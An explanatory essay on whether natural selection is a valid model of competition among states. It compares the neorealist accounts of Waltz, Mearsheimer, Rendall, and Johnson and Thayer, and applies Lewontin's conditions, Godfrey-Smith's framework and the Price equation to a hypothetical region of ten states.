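# Is Darwinian Selection a Valid Model of Competition Among States?

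## What does it mean to say that states are selected?

Some theorists of international politics use a model from biology to explain how states behave. They argue that when states compete, some ways of organising and arming a country succeed and others fail, and that the successful ways become common over time. This argument belongs mainly to neorealism, the theory that anarchy and the distribution of power, not the character of states, explain the main patterns of international politics. Critics answer that states are few, rarely die and learn deliberately, so competition among them is not much like natural selection among organisms.

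In this literature, anarchy means the absence of any government above states, not disorder. Trade, treaties and long stretches of peace all occur under it. A shopkeeper whose neighbour seizes the shop can go to the police and the courts, but no authority above states is strong enough to make one state return a province it has seized from another. The state that lost the province can protest, call on allies or take the matter to the United Nations. Whether a state keeps its territory therefore depends largely on its own army, wealth and allies. Any trait that affects these may also affect which states last and which grow, so a theory of selection could apply to states.

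Suppose a region has ten states, each with 10 million people. Seven rely on paid volunteers. The other three have conscription, a legal duty to serve in the army, and can field more soldiers. This example leaves out nearly everything about real wars, but it shows what one has to believe to say that states are selected.

### What selection requires

Natural selection occurs when traits become more or less common because their carriers survive and reproduce at different rates. The biologist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions in *The Units of Selection*. Members of a population must differ (variation), the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce (differential reproduction), and offspring must tend to resemble their parents in the traits that differ (inheritance).

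The ten states meet the condition of variation, since some conscript and others do not. They meet the condition of differential reproduction if conscript states last longer, grow faster or attract more imitators. Inheritance is harder to establish because states do not have offspring in any ordinary sense. The usual substitute is persistence: a state that conscripts in one generation probably conscripts in the next, since the law, the barracks and the registers of young men remain in place. Selection requires all three conditions. If all ten states conscripted, there would be nothing to select among. If conscription had no effect on a state's prospects, its frequency might still change by chance, which biologists call drift, but it would not tend to rise or fall. And if every government decided whether to conscript by tossing a coin each decade, the success of conscript states in one war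 would not affect how many states conscripted in the next.

Lewontin's conditions are general in two ways that matter for states. They do not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so culture can produce the resemblance between generations as well as genes can. They also do not require competition for a scarce resource. Lewontin observed that two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one strain divides faster than the other. *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a textbook chapter in the philosophy of biology, treats Lewontin's summary as a conditional claim that if a population meets the conditions, its traits can be expected to evolve. Whether real states meet them is a separate and contested question.

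The analogy concerns states and their traits, such as conscription laws, not human genes. Some analysts try to show that genetic evolution affects how states behave, but in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, the political scientist Rendall (2022) sets that project aside and calls the argument "strictly analogical".

"Fitness" means a unit's expected success in surviving and passing on its traits, though theorists dispute what should count as success for a state. It does not imply merit, nor does it simply mean "whatever survived", which would make the theory true by definition. Rendall points out that if a lion happens to catch the faster of two gazelles, that does not make the slower one fitter. Similarly, a state that survives a war by luck has not shown that its army was any good.

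### Elimination, growth and copying

Three processes can make conscription more common in the region, and discussions of "survival of the fittest" often fail to distinguish them. Each row of the table after the first starts with the same ten states and shows the result of only one process.

| | States with conscription | Share of the population of the region's independent states |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 of 10 | 30% |
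| Elimination: an outside empire conquers two volunteer-army states | 3 of 8 | 37.5% |
| Growth: each conscript state takes provinces with 5 million people from volunteer-army neighbours | 3 of 10 | 45% |
| Copying: four more governments introduce conscription | 7 of 10 | 70% |

Most people who hear the word "Darwinian" think of elimination. This process doesn't require anyone to understand what is happening. No government in the region has changed its policy, yet a larger share of states now use conscription because two states without it have disappeared. But elimination does require many states to disappear. For it alone to make conscription universal, all seven volunteer-army states would have to go.

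Selection through growth can happen even when every state survives. The number of conscript states stays at three, so a biologist who measured a trait by the number of organisms carrying it would see no change. Among firms and states, as Rendall notes, size matters too. Corner shops outnumber branches of Walmart, but nobody would study corner shops to learn how the retail market works. Three conscript states with 45 million people between them will influence the region's politics more than three with 30 million, and their neighbours will have to plan around their armies.

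Conscription can also spread by copying. Four governments decide that their neighbours' conscription works, and adopt it. No state disappears and no border moves, but conscription spreads further than it did by either of the other routes. Scholars of international politics call this emulation. Rendall borrows a distinction from the philosophy of biology between "having students" and "having babies": a state can pass on its traits to other states that copy it, or to colonies that it founds. Rendall thinks students matter far more, because the colonies of great powers hardly ever become great powers themselves. The United States is the only clear exception.

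Copying can also allow a trait to spread while the state that first had it declines. In Rendall's example, modern nationalism helped Napoleonic France conquer half of Europe, but Germany copied it, and a unified, nationalistic Germany then eclipsed France. The same could happen in the region of ten. The first state to conscript has an advantage over its neighbours only until they conscript too, and if one of them is more populous, the first state may end up worse off than before.

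In practice, elimination, growth and imitation occur together. When a conscript state annexes a whole neighbour, it removes a rival and grows, while other governments watch and draw conclusions. If conscription were found everywhere a century later, that fact alone would not show how it had spread. Elimination would have left evidence of states that disappeared, and growth would have left evidence of borders that moved. If governments had copied one another, the archives should contain records of military missions, translated manuals and ministers' arguments about the neighbours' army.

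### Houseflies and firms

The analogy reached international politics through economics. Standard theory described firms as if their managers calculated the exact output and price that would bring the most profit. In 1939, as Levallois recounts in *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (2008), Robert Hall and Charles Hitch argued that businessmen instead set prices by a rule of thumb based on their full costs. A long controversy followed, because it was hard to see why anyone should trust the theory if managers did not make the calculations it described.

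In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that managers cannot follow the instruction "maximise profit" under uncertainty, because every course of action has a spread of possible results and the spreads overlap. He added that economists do not need managers to follow it, because firms that make money stay in business and firms that lose money close, whether the people in charge are shrewd, lazy or lucky.

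Alchian imagined travellers leaving Chicago on roads they have picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only people still moving are on that road, and an onlooker who knew where the petrol was could have predicted this without knowing anything about the travellers. If the petrol moves to another road, the pattern of traffic changes, although no traveller has changed route.

The same reasoning applies to a rise in wages. Suppose every businessman tells a survey that he has not changed his workforce. Firms that already used less labour per unit of capital now have lower relative costs and are more likely to survive, so the average firm comes to use less labour even though no firm has adjusted. In the region of ten states, elimination could raise the average army size in the same way, without any government recruiting more soldiers. The prediction is about the population,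 not about what any particular firm or state will do.

A year later another economist, Enke (1951), illustrated the idea in a footnote to *On maximizing profits*, which Rendall quotes, with houseflies inside a warm house on a cold night. Someone who saw only those flies might credit them with the good sense to come indoors, but "flies that are just as clever are dying outside." Likewise, the surviving businessmen did something good enough, though not necessarily the best thing or for the right reason.

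Now suppose that after a century of wars every surviving state in the region has conscription. Their rulers need not have understood modern warfare. One king may have introduced conscription to discipline the peasantry, a republic may have done so because it held that citizens owe service, and a third state may never have repealed an old feudal levy. Other rulers were just as intelligent, but their states had no conscripts and did not survive. Selection would then have produced a set of states that looks as though intelligent planners designed it. To find out whether anyone did, one would have to study the states that failed as well as those that survived.

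Milton Friedman wrote in his 1953 essay on method, which Rendall quotes, that a firm's conduct might rest on "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot". He reasoned that only firms whose conduct happened to maximise profit would survive. Economists could therefore go on describing firms *as if* they maximised profit, even if no manager had ever calculated how to do so.

This goes further than Alchian did. For Alchian, a firm needs positive profits to survive, not the greatest possible profits, and it only has to do better than its actual competitors, even if they all perform poorly. An economist who expects firms to converge on the best possible action "may be pushing his luck too far". The difference matters for states because, even if those with hopeless armies tend to disappear, the survivors will not necessarily act as if each had worked out the best available policy. A state can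 survive with a half-hearted conscription law if most other states also have bad armies.

Another difficulty, which Alchian acknowledged, is that survival can be due to luck. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians are paired off to toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs will still be playing, though none of the leaders has any skill. Similarly, we can't tell whether a firm has lasted a century, or a state five centuries, through skill or luck without knowing how many others started and what risks they faced.

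The economist Edith Penrose raised a different objection to the analogy in 1952. Animals produce more young than can survive, but she argued that nothing ensures that more firms appear than the market can support, and that observation gives no reason to think competition is so fierce that only the best adapted survive. Rendall considers the objection even stronger against theories of states, because states die less often than firms. The objection does not rule out selection altogether, since Lewontin's bacteria had plenty of broth and the faster strain still became more common. But when food is plentiful, the slower strain survives as a smaller share of a growing population, and nothing forces it to behave like its rival. Penrose's objection therefore weakens the "as if" claim most, because that claim requires competition harsh enough to eliminate firms or states that do not fit.

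Kenneth Waltz, the founder of neorealism, applied the economists' argument to states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Scholars had by then begun to doubt that governments were rational or even unified, much as economists had earlier doubted that managers calculated. Selection allowed Waltz to keep the conclusions of realism without assuming clever statesmen or a human lust for power. He did not cite Alchian, Enke or Friedman, and Rendall infers their influence only from similarities in their reasoning, though there are many. Like Alchian, Waltz separates competition from imitation and declines to predict what any single actor will do, and his use of "as if" resembles Friedman's.

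If Waltz was right, good intentions may count for little in international politics. Suppose a new government in one of the three conscript states abolishes conscription because it sincerely wants better relations with its neighbours. Where elimination and growth are strong, its sincerity doesn't protect it. The neighbours take its provinces or the whole country, and the region goes on much as before. Where competition is weak, the same government might keep its small volunteer army for a hundred years without harm. And if conscription spread because governments copied what they admired, then what they admire affects which policies spread, and some of them may copy the abolition.

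## What do neorealists say anarchy selects for?

Neorealists agree that anarchy favours some kinds of state over others, but they disagree about which. Waltz expected it to favour states that look after their own security. Later theorists have argued that it favours states that gather as much power as they can, or states that pursue influence even when this puts them in danger. A state can have one of these traits without the others. Switzerland, for example, has guarded its security for two centuries without trying to dominate anyone.

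### Attention to security

Waltz's theory assumes that states are the main actors in an anarchic system and that their first motive is to survive, as the political scientist John Mearsheimer (2009) explains in *Reckless States and Realism*. Waltz concludes that states will care about the balance of power, meaning how their strength compares with that of their rivals.

It doesn't follow that states will manage their strength sensibly. Waltz wrote that his theory "requires no assumptions of rationality" and relied instead on two processes, competition and socialization. In competition, states that neglect their security lose rank, territory or independence. In socialization, governments adopt practices that have worked for others. In the region of ten states, elimination and growth would both count as competition, and copying conscription would count as socialization. Waltz treated competition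 and socialization as two aspects of one process that makes states more alike.

According to Rendall, Waltz expected successful states to put expedience before ideology, avoid depending on other states, and turn down cooperation when a partner would gain more from it than they would. For example, a state might refuse a trade agreement that would make it $2 billion richer and its neighbour $5 billion richer, even though both would gain, because the neighbour could spend the difference on its army and no higher authority would stop it from using that army.

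Waltz also expected successful states to show restraint. When one state becomes too strong, others balance against it by building up their own forces or forming an alliance. Waltz therefore thought that a bid for hegemony, meaning dominance over a region or the whole system, would fail, as the bids of Napoleonic France, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan did. He wrote that the first concern of states is "not to maximize power, but to maintain their positions in the system". In his theory, anarchy thus favours states that attend to their security and know when to limit their pursuit of power. Scholars call this view defensive realism.

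Waltz insisted that his theory concerned patterns across the system and "will not predict the outbreak of particular wars". He thought predicting those would require a separate theory of foreign policy that dealt with each country's domestic politics. This limit follows from the selection argument, which concerns what happens to states after they have acted. In 416 BC the small island of Melos refused to submit to Athens, and the Athenians killed its men and enslaved everyone else. Rendall points out that the refusal is an anomaly for any theory in which states rationally pursue their security. Waltz's theory allows for it, because he expected only that imprudent states would tend to suffer for their imprudence.

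In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), Waltz gave another reason for looking beyond individual states. He argued that differences among states and their leaders do not closely match differences in outcomes, so some of the causes must lie in the structure of the system. The earlier realist Hans Morgenthau had come close to arguing that an inborn human lust for power was enough to cause war. Waltz rejected that view, though he did not deny that causes inside states matter too.

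Waltz believed that dominant powers had often behaved badly, and he told a conference in 2008 that "state learning is not impressive". Mearsheimer finds no sign in Waltz's writings that he thought states had become more strategic over time. Yet if foolish states have suffered for centuries, and governments copy prudent ones, foolish behaviour should have become rarer. Perhaps new reckless governments come to power as fast as old ones fail, much as mutation keeps reintroducing harmful genes. Or perhaps the consequences are too mild or too slow to make much difference. Either explanation would resolve the contradiction, but selection would then explain less about how states behave.

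### Power as the safest choice

Mearsheimer's own theory, offensive realism, has a different winning trait and a different kind of argument behind it. The political scientists Dominic Johnson and Bradley Thayer, in *The evolution of offensive realism*, list its five assumptions:

- The international system is anarchic.
- Every great power has some capacity to attack others.
- No state can be certain of another's intentions.
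- Survival is the primary goal of great powers.
- Great powers are rational.

A government in this position can reason as follows. A neighbouring state could attack, and even if it is friendly now, it may not be in twenty years. Nobody is obliged to come to the rescue. The stronger a state is relative to its neighbours, the less likely they are to attack it and the better its chances if they do. It should therefore take opportunities to gain power when the likely benefits exceed the losses, and it would be safest as a hegemon. If every government reasons this way, they will all fear one another and compete for power, although none began with a wish to conquer.

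This is a rational-choice argument, because it derives what states do from what they want and believe. It does not require any state to fail. If the region of ten states had come into existence last week, with intelligent and frightened governments, Mearsheimer would expect them to begin competing for power at once. Selection would have had no time to work, since no state would yet have suffered for its policies and no government would have had a success to copy. Evidence that states rarely die, or that they do not pass on their traits, is therefore a problem for Waltz but mostly not for Mearsheimer. Evidence that governments do not reason this way would seriously weaken Mearsheimer's argument.

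Mearsheimer has a fairly demanding idea of rationality. Rational states understand their surroundings, compare how likely different strategies are to succeed and what they could gain or lose by each, and consider both immediate and long-term effects. They still make mistakes, because rivals hide their strength and their aims, so a lost war does not prove that starting it was irrational. Rendall objects that the theory gives no reason to expect such good judgement from states, especially when rulers' interests differ from their countries'. He also finds it preposterous to treat Hitler's foreign policy as a rational attempt to make Germany more secure. A selection theorist can answer the first objection by claiming that states with bad judgement tend to disappear, but Mearsheimer cannot use that answer without facing the same problems as Waltz.

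In 2009 Mearsheimer argued that if great powers are often reckless, as Waltz believed, the world should be more competitive than Waltz described, even for states that behave rationally. A prudent state with reckless neighbours cannot rely on deterrence, because a reckless government may start a war that it is likely to lose. Nor can it rely on allies, because they may be foolish too and fail to help in time. Its best protection is to be much stronger than any likely attacker, and it may even have reason to attack first. Mearsheimer suggests that Germany's rivals would have done better to fight a preventive war in 1936 than to wait for Hitler to grow stronger. The reckless state sees its neighbours arming and becomes more aggressive in turn.

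This criticism matters for the evolutionary analogy because it implies that anarchy alone does not determine which trait wins. In Alchian's story of the travellers leaving Chicago, the petrol stations stay on the same road whatever the travellers do. A state's environment consists largely of other states, so whether restraint benefits it depends on how they behave. If they reliably balance against a bid for dominance, the bid will usually fail and selection will favour restraint, but otherwise it may succeed. No effective coalition formed against Prussia between 1862 and 1870, when Bismarck won three wars and united Germany. Mearsheimer also cites three cases, collected by Stephen Van Evera, in which a state achieved hegemony: Rome, the Qin in ancient China, and the United States in the western hemisphere during the nineteenth century.

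Mearsheimer also argues that a theory unable to predict what great powers do is unlikely to predict the results of what they do. As a general claim, this is too strong, since Alchian could predict that higher wages would reduce the average firm's use of labour without predicting any single firm's decision. But he had many firms to average over, and in a system of five or six great powers, one unusual government can change the outcome for everybody. Mearsheimer gives an example that supports his case. Europe had several great powers from 1815 to 1914, and they fought only four wars with one another, none nearly as deadly as the two world wars that followed. The number of great powers had not changed enough to explain the difference. If the world wars resulted from foolish bids for hegemony, as Waltz's theory implies, then much of the explanation lies in the governments that made those bids.

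### Influence at the top

Rendall goes back to selection but changes what states are competing for. Survival is so easy that it can't separate good policies from bad ones, since countries as different as Norway, Niger and North Korea all survive. Even in harsher centuries, Spain, Portugal, the Netherlands and Sweden gave up competing as great powers and outlived stronger states. Waltz knew that states seldom die, and replied that great powers still rise and fall in rank, as large firms do in markets where bankruptcies are rare. Rendall thinks this is a good reply, but he notices that it changes the theory's meaning of fitness from a propensity to survive to a propensity to reach the top and stay there. The policies that keep a state safe may not be the ones that make it a great power.

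Rendall illustrates the difference with Sweden and Prussia. Sweden was a great power in the seventeenth century, then dropped out of the competition and enjoyed about three centuries of relative peace. Prussia rose through a series of wars and became the core of the German Empire, which twice fought for dominance in Europe and was partitioned by the victors after the second attempt. Sweden is the better model for a government that cares most about security, and Prussia for one that wants to shape European politics. Rendall quotes the German general Helmuth von Moltke the younger, who complained during the Moroccan crisis of 1911 that without a firmer stand the Germans could "make money without interference and develop into ninnies". Moltke would have had little reason to complain if security had been his priority.

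The contrast between Germany and Sweden shows that influence and security do not always go together, but it is weak evidence about which traits anarchy selects for. Sweden built an empire around the Baltic by conquest and lost most of it to a coalition in the Great Northern War of 1700 to 1721. Its long peace came mainly afterwards, so it did not lose its rank by being peaceable. Expansion therefore contributed to both Sweden's rise and its decline. Germany also had a far larger population and much more coal than Sweden, so these two cases cannot show how much of the difference was due to ambition.

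Rendall defines a state's fitness as its expected influence over international relations. He prefers influence to power because a state can have power and leave it unused, as the United States largely did between the world wars. Influence can be unintended, and it includes the effect a state has when others copy it. Rulers do not have to pursue influence deliberately. They may fight for God or the nation, or believe that they are only defending themselves. If such beliefs lead states to expand, and states that expand are more likely to become great powers, then the rulers of leading states will tend to hold such beliefs.

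The traits that bring influence can be material, such as coal and steel, or institutional, such as a system for raising taxes and troops. Rendall adds traits he calls volitional, which affect what a state wants to do with its resources, and uses them to explain why great powers take risks. He argues that extreme nationalism gave Germany and Japan more influence in the 1930s than their resources alone would have, while the United States had less influence than its resources allowed until the 1940s because it lacked the will to use them. But the American case can also be read against him, since the country became immensely strong before it acquired the ambitions of a great power. If strength often comes first, expansionist beliefs may be as much a result of high rank as a cause of it.

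Rendall argues that it is not true by definition that the fittest states have the most influence, because fitness means *expected* influence. As with the two gazelles, luck may make a state's actual influence higher or lower than expected.

This answers the logical objection, but we still need a way to judge how fit a state was without looking at how influential it became. A biologist can time hundreds of gazelles before a lion chases them. Rendall compares the fittest state to the baseball team with the best chance of winning the most games over a season, but a major-league season has 162 games and great powers fight only a few major wars in a century. He accepts that we often identify the relevant traits by working backwards from outcomes to the best explanation. This method makes it easy to attribute a state's success to whatever traits it happened to have.

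The choice of period raises a similar difficulty. Rendall accepts that a trait can increase fitness in the short run and reduce it in the long run, and thinks extreme nationalism did both for Germany and Japan. That may well be true, but an analyst who chooses the period after seeing the result can attribute every rise to short-run fitness and every fall to long-run unfitness, so no outcome could count against the theory. To test it, one could use only what was known in 1815 to classify European states by how far their institutions and official beliefs favoured expansion, then compare states with similar populations and industries to see which had gained influence by 1865.

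Rendall's argument about risk also does not show that competition selects for recklessness in his sense of fitness. Rendall compares great-power politics to the casino at Monte Carlo, where only players willing to stake a lot reach the top tables. Suppose that 100 cautious states each end up with 10 units of influence, an invented measure. Of 100 reckless states, 5 end up with 100 units each and 95 with 2 each. The reckless states average 6.9 units, so the cautious states have higher expected influence and are fitter by Rendall's definition. Yet the five most influential states are all reckless. A system could therefore have reckless great powers even if recklessness reduced a state's expected influence. This would still explain much of what Rendall wants to explain about Napoleon or Putin.

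### Evolved human psychology

Johnson and Thayer also connect evolution with offensive realism, but they mean the evolution of people. In their view, states behave as Mearsheimer predicts partly because people run them, and natural selection gave people the necessary dispositions. Most of this selection happened in the Pleistocene, which they date from 2 million to about 10,000 years ago, when our ancestors lived in small groups with no authority above them. Food, territory and mates were limited. Individuals who put their own survival first, sought high rank and distrusted outsiders tended to leave more descendants. Johnson and Thayer call these traits egoism, dominance and ingroup/outgroup bias, and match them to the self-help, power maximization and fear that Mearsheimer attributes to states.

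Some of Johnson and Thayer's evidence comes from other animals. Over about ten years, chimpanzees from the Ngogo community in Uganda killed 18 members of a neighbouring group, took over its land and enlarged their territory by more than 20 percent. Johnson and Thayer also report that around 15 percent of male deaths in small-scale indigenous societies occurred in warfare, compared with about 1 percent in the United States and Europe in the twentieth century. Both chimpanzees and hunter-gatherers tend to attack when they outnumber their victims and to avoid even fights. The disposition Johnson and Thayer describe is therefore conditional, leading to aggression when the attacker faces little risk.

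In this argument, natural selection acted on people, genes carried the traits, and nearly all of the selection happened before states existed. Evidence for this argument is not evidence for Waltz's, or vice versa. This one could be correct even if no state had ever conquered or copied another, and Waltz's could be correct even if people were gentle by nature, since a few aggressive states might be enough to endanger the rest.

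If Johnson and Thayer are right, their argument can explain some things that neorealism leaves out. Leaders may enjoy power for its own sake, not merely accept it as necessary for national security. We should also find similar struggles inside states, in civil wars, election campaigns and loosely regulated markets. They write that the anarchic state system is not required for offensive realist behaviour, "only humans are". In their view, anarchy just removes the constraints on this behaviour.

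Johnson and Thayer's theory is much less useful for explaining why states differ. Swedes and Prussians had the same evolved psychology, but their countries took opposite courses after 1721. Johnson and Thayer can reply that circumstances activate or subdue these dispositions, and they suggest that Western Europeans are less fearful because they feel secure under American protection. That is plausible, but it explains the difference by circumstances rather than human nature. They also acknowledge that their predictions about states are the same as Mearsheimer's, so the conduct of states cannot show which theory has the right cause. And a leader's appetite for power becomes policy only through ministers, generals and sometimes voters, a step that studies of chimpanzees and hunter-gatherers cannot test.

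### What each version predicts

A conscript state in the region of ten might have secure borders and a chance to seize a neighbour's province at moderate risk. Waltz would expect a coalition to punish the state if it kept taking such chances, but would not predict whether it would take this one. Mearsheimer would expect it to seize the province if the gain in power was worth the risk. Rendall would not predict its decision either, but would expect the region's leading states to be ones that had taken such chances. Johnson and Thayer would expect its leaders to be tempted, especially if little at home restrained them.

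| | What wins or drives behaviour | What we should observe | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waltz | Attention to security, with restraint | States that neglect defence or overreach lose rank or territory more often than others, and successful practices spread | Careless and overreaching states do as well as prudent ones over long periods |
| Mearsheimer | Calculated pursuit of power | Great powers expand when the odds are good and hold back when they are bad | Great powers often pass up cheap gains, or gamble against odds they could see were bad |
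| Rendall | Traits that increase expected influence, even at some cost to security | Among states with similar resources, those with expansionist beliefs and institutions more often become and remain great powers | Expansionist beliefs make no difference among states with similar resources, or appear only after a state has risen |
| Johnson and Thayer | Evolved egoism, dominance and fear of outsiders | Leaders seek power wherever constraints are weak, at home as well as abroad | Leaders under weak constraints show no such tendency |

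Only Waltz and Rendall make claims about selection among states. Both claims require states to differ in lasting ways and to fare better or worse because of those differences. Waltz and Rendall disagree most clearly about states that expand beyond what their safety requires. The evidence favours Waltz if such states usually lose their rank within a few decades while restrained states of similar strength keep theirs, and it favours Rendall if the expanding states usually gain influence and keep it. Rendall expects this pattern to be weaker among democracies, where voters tend to reward leaders who keep them safe.

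Individual wars are harder to use as tests because the same war can fit several versions. Rendall argues that Russia, with its large nuclear arsenal, did not need to seize Crimea or invade Ukraine to survive, but that Western policy did threaten its influence. Russia's government might still have believed that its security was at stake, and Mearsheimer's theory allows for honest miscalculation. We would need evidence of what Russian leaders knew and feared when they decided to tell whether they misjudged their security or were pursuing influence. Rendall's own theory does not depend on the answer, because it concerns which states become and remain great powers, whatever their leaders believe.

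## Do states vary, inherit and reproduce as selection requires?

States differ, as Waltz's and Rendall's arguments require, and many of their traits last for generations. Reproduction is the harder condition to meet, because states have very few offspring unless a state that copies another's army counts as the other's offspring. Whether we count it can change how much of a trend we attribute to selection.

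Lewontin's conditions read like a test that a population either passes or fails. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, treats the matter as one of degree. Paradigm populations can evolve new and useful structures, while others meet the conditions only minimally or marginally. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor (2012), in the review *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, lists five properties that he uses to place them:

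- V, how much the members vary.
- H, how faithfully traits pass from parent to offspring.
- α, how much one member's reproductive success affects another's.
- C, how smoothly fitness changes as a trait changes.
- S, how far fitness depends on a member's own characteristics and not on outside events such as a lightning strike.

### Differences that affect a state's prospects

States vary in all the ways Rendall lists. Norway has oil and Japan has almost none, Switzerland has conscription and Britain does not, and in the 1930s Japan's government wanted an empire while Denmark's did not. There is less variation among great powers, because a system with five of them can contain at most five combinations of traits.

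Traits also occur together. If the militarised states in a region happen to have its coal, they may grow because of the coal, and militarism will become more influential even if it does not help them. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, discusses this pattern as a "correlated response". He argues that a trait evolves by natural selection only if differences in that trait help to cause differences in reproduction. A theorist who says that anarchy selects for militarism therefore has to separate the effect of militarism from that of coal.

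Location can matter more than any policy. In 1940 Germany overran Belgium and Norway but not Switzerland or Sweden. The legal scholar John Setear, whom Rendall quotes, doubts that the Swiss and Swedes had conducted foreign policy so much more skilfully than the Belgians and Norwegians. On Godfrey-Smith's scale, S, the degree to which differences in fitness depend on intrinsic features, was low because the fate of a small European state in 1940 depended heavily on where it was.

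The effect of a trait can also be very uneven. A state whose neighbour can attack with 200,000 soldiers may be about as safe with 300,000 defenders as with 250,000, but in serious danger with 100,000. Selection would then have little effect on army size over much of the range and a drastic effect at one point. O'Connor objects that a single value of C can hide this, because a landscape that is half flat and half rugged may have the same average as one that is moderately smooth throughout. Godfrey-Smith accepts that such properties may allow only rough scores, perhaps just high and low, and offers his scheme as an aid to thinking. Rough scores are probably all anyone can expect for states.

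Lewontin did not require members of a population to compete for anything scarce, but *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) defends Godfrey-Smith's view that reproductive competition (α) is a core attribute of paradigm Darwinian populations. Wars over territory fit that description fairly well, since one state gains the province that another loses. Growth through trade or industry fits less well, because both neighbours can become richer.

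### What carries a trait through time

Animals carry their traits in genes. Rendall proposes that states carry theirs in lasting material resources, strategic culture (a country's beliefs and preferences about international relations) and the institutions that embody that culture, including the procedures for choosing leaders. For example, a military academy can teach a doctrine to young officers, and the army can promote those who accept it until they run the academy themselves. The doctrine can then persist without a minister deciding each year to keep it.

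Rendall uses this idea to answer Mearsheimer, who has complained that remaking the world in its own image is part of America's "DNA". Rendall replies that if the United States had lacked such a strategic culture, some other country would hold its position, and Mearsheimer would be complaining about that country.

Selection requires only that parents and offspring be more alike than randomly chosen members of the two generations (Godfrey-Smith 2007), so the resemblance does not have to be close. Germany in 1900 differed from Prussia in 1850 in many ways, but it would still meet this standard if its army resembled the Prussian army of 1850 more than the average army of 1900 did.

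But persistence alone doesn't prove inheritance. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* criticises inferring from a culture's stability that its contents are faithfully transmitted. The biologist John Endler's definition of selection, which Godfrey-Smith quotes, requires a relationship between parents and offspring that is at least partly independent of their shared environment. Finland has had conscription since it became independent, but it has also bordered Russia throughout, so each generation of Finns might have chosen conscription afresh for the same reason. Sweden ended peacetime conscription in 2010 and decided to bring it back in 2017, three years after Russia annexed Crimea. That looks more like a response to danger than the inheritance of a fixed trait.

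Even a strongly inherited trait may fail to spread. Godfrey-Smith adapts an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which wealth runs in families and wealthier parents have more children, but children tend to be somewhat poorer than their parents. This decline exactly offsets the higher birth rate of the wealthy, so the distribution of wealth does not change. Something similar could happen among states if militarised countries gained ground during wars but let their armies decay in peacetime.

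### What would a state's offspring be?

Godfrey-Smith (2009) describes reproduction in the ordinary sense as particular existing individuals causing a new individual of the same kind to exist. Colonies fit this description best. Britain founded settlements in Australia that became a state with a parliament and courts much like Britain's. But it is hard to say when a colony stops being part of its parent. Godfrey-Smith describes groves of quaking aspen in which hundreds of apparently separate trees grow from one root system, and botanists disagree about whether a new trunk is an offspring or more of the same plant. It is similarly hard to say when Canada became separate from Britain, because it gained a federal government in 1867 but Britain's parliament kept a formal role in amending its constitution until 1982.

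Successor states are more numerous than former colonies that became great powers, but counting them as offspring can assign high fitness to a state that collapsed. Fifteen states emerged from the Soviet Union when it broke up in 1991. If fitness were the number of offspring, the Soviet Union would therefore have been one of the fittest states of the century. Scholars usually classify a state's breakup as its death, not as successful reproduction like the division of a bacterium.

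That leaves imitators, the "students" that Rendall thinks matter most. An imitator receives no territory or people from the state it copies, but this doesn't rule it out as offspring. Godfrey-Smith describes "formal reproduction", in which a parent contributes form but no matter. Retroviruses such as HIV reproduce this way, and they evolve by natural selection. A retrovirus causes an infected cell to copy the viral genes into its own DNA, and the cell then builds new virus particles from its own materials.

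A state that imitates another is more like a prion, the kind of misfolded protein that causes mad cow disease. A prion can make another protein with the same sequence fold in the same abnormal way. Godfrey-Smith considers this a very dubious case of reproduction, because it comes close to merely changing the shape of a protein that already existed. A state that adopts its neighbour's conscription law likewise already had its people, borders and tax offices.

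Parentage is often unclear as well. The behavioural scientist Daniel Nettle argues in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (2020) that inheritance requires influence to run one way, from identifiable ancestors to identifiable descendants. In his example, one researcher suggests a theory, a colleague drafts it, the first finds a flaw and the second revises it. Both have influenced the result, but neither is the other's ancestor. Two neighbours in an arms race are in a similar position because each keeps changing its army in response to the other. If a government borrows from six foreign armies at once, it is also hard to say which of the six has reproduced.

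### Separating selection from copying

The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, makes these choices explicit. It divides the change in the average value of a trait into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Consider ten states again, but suppose that four of them are militarised, meaning that they conscript and spend heavily on arms. The symbols then have these meanings:

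- z is a state's trait value: 1 if it is militarised at the start and 0 if it is not.
- z̄ is the average of z, which here is the militarised share of states, and Δz̄ is the change in that share.
- w is a state's fitness, measured by how many descendants it has at the end. A state that survives counts as its own single descendant, so w is 1. A state that dies has w = 0.
- w̄ is the average of w over all the states that existed at the start.
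- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait: the average of w times z, minus w̄ times z̄. It is positive if militarised states tend to be fitter.
- Δz is the difference between a state's own trait value and the average value among its descendants.
- E(wΔz) is the average of w times Δz over the starting states. Multiplying by w means that changes count for more in lines with more descendants.

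The first term measures selection and the second measures transmission, which includes every change between a unit and its descendants. The equation shows how much of a known change came from selection and how much from transmission. Nettle stresses that it predicts nothing. We can fill it in only once we know which units survived and which changed.

Suppose one unmilitarised state dies and nothing else happens. Nine of the ten states survive, so w̄ is 0.9. All four militarised states survive, so the average of w times z is 0.4. The covariance is 0.4 − (0.9 × 0.4) = 0.04, and dividing by 0.9 gives 0.044. No survivor has changed, so the transmission term is zero. The militarised share therefore rises from 0.40 to 0.44, or four states out of nine.

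This small rise is weak evidence that militarism helped, because a state picked at random to die would still have had a 60 percent chance of being unmilitarised. Nettle takes selection to mean a non-zero covariance, but Godfrey-Smith's causal requirement is more useful here, because to apply it we have to ask *why* the state died. Godfrey-Smith also denies that deaths alone are a full case of evolution by natural selection, since no state has reproduced. Deaths can change the mix of existing kinds of state without adding new kinds.

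Suppose that, besides the one death, three of the five surviving unmilitarised states copy their militarised neighbours. Seven of the nine surviving states are then militarised, a share of 0.78. The selection term is still 0.044. Three survivors have changed from 0 to 1, so E(wΔz) is 3/10, or 0.3, and dividing by 0.9 gives a transmission term of 0.333. Transmission accounts for about 88 percent of the total rise of 0.378.

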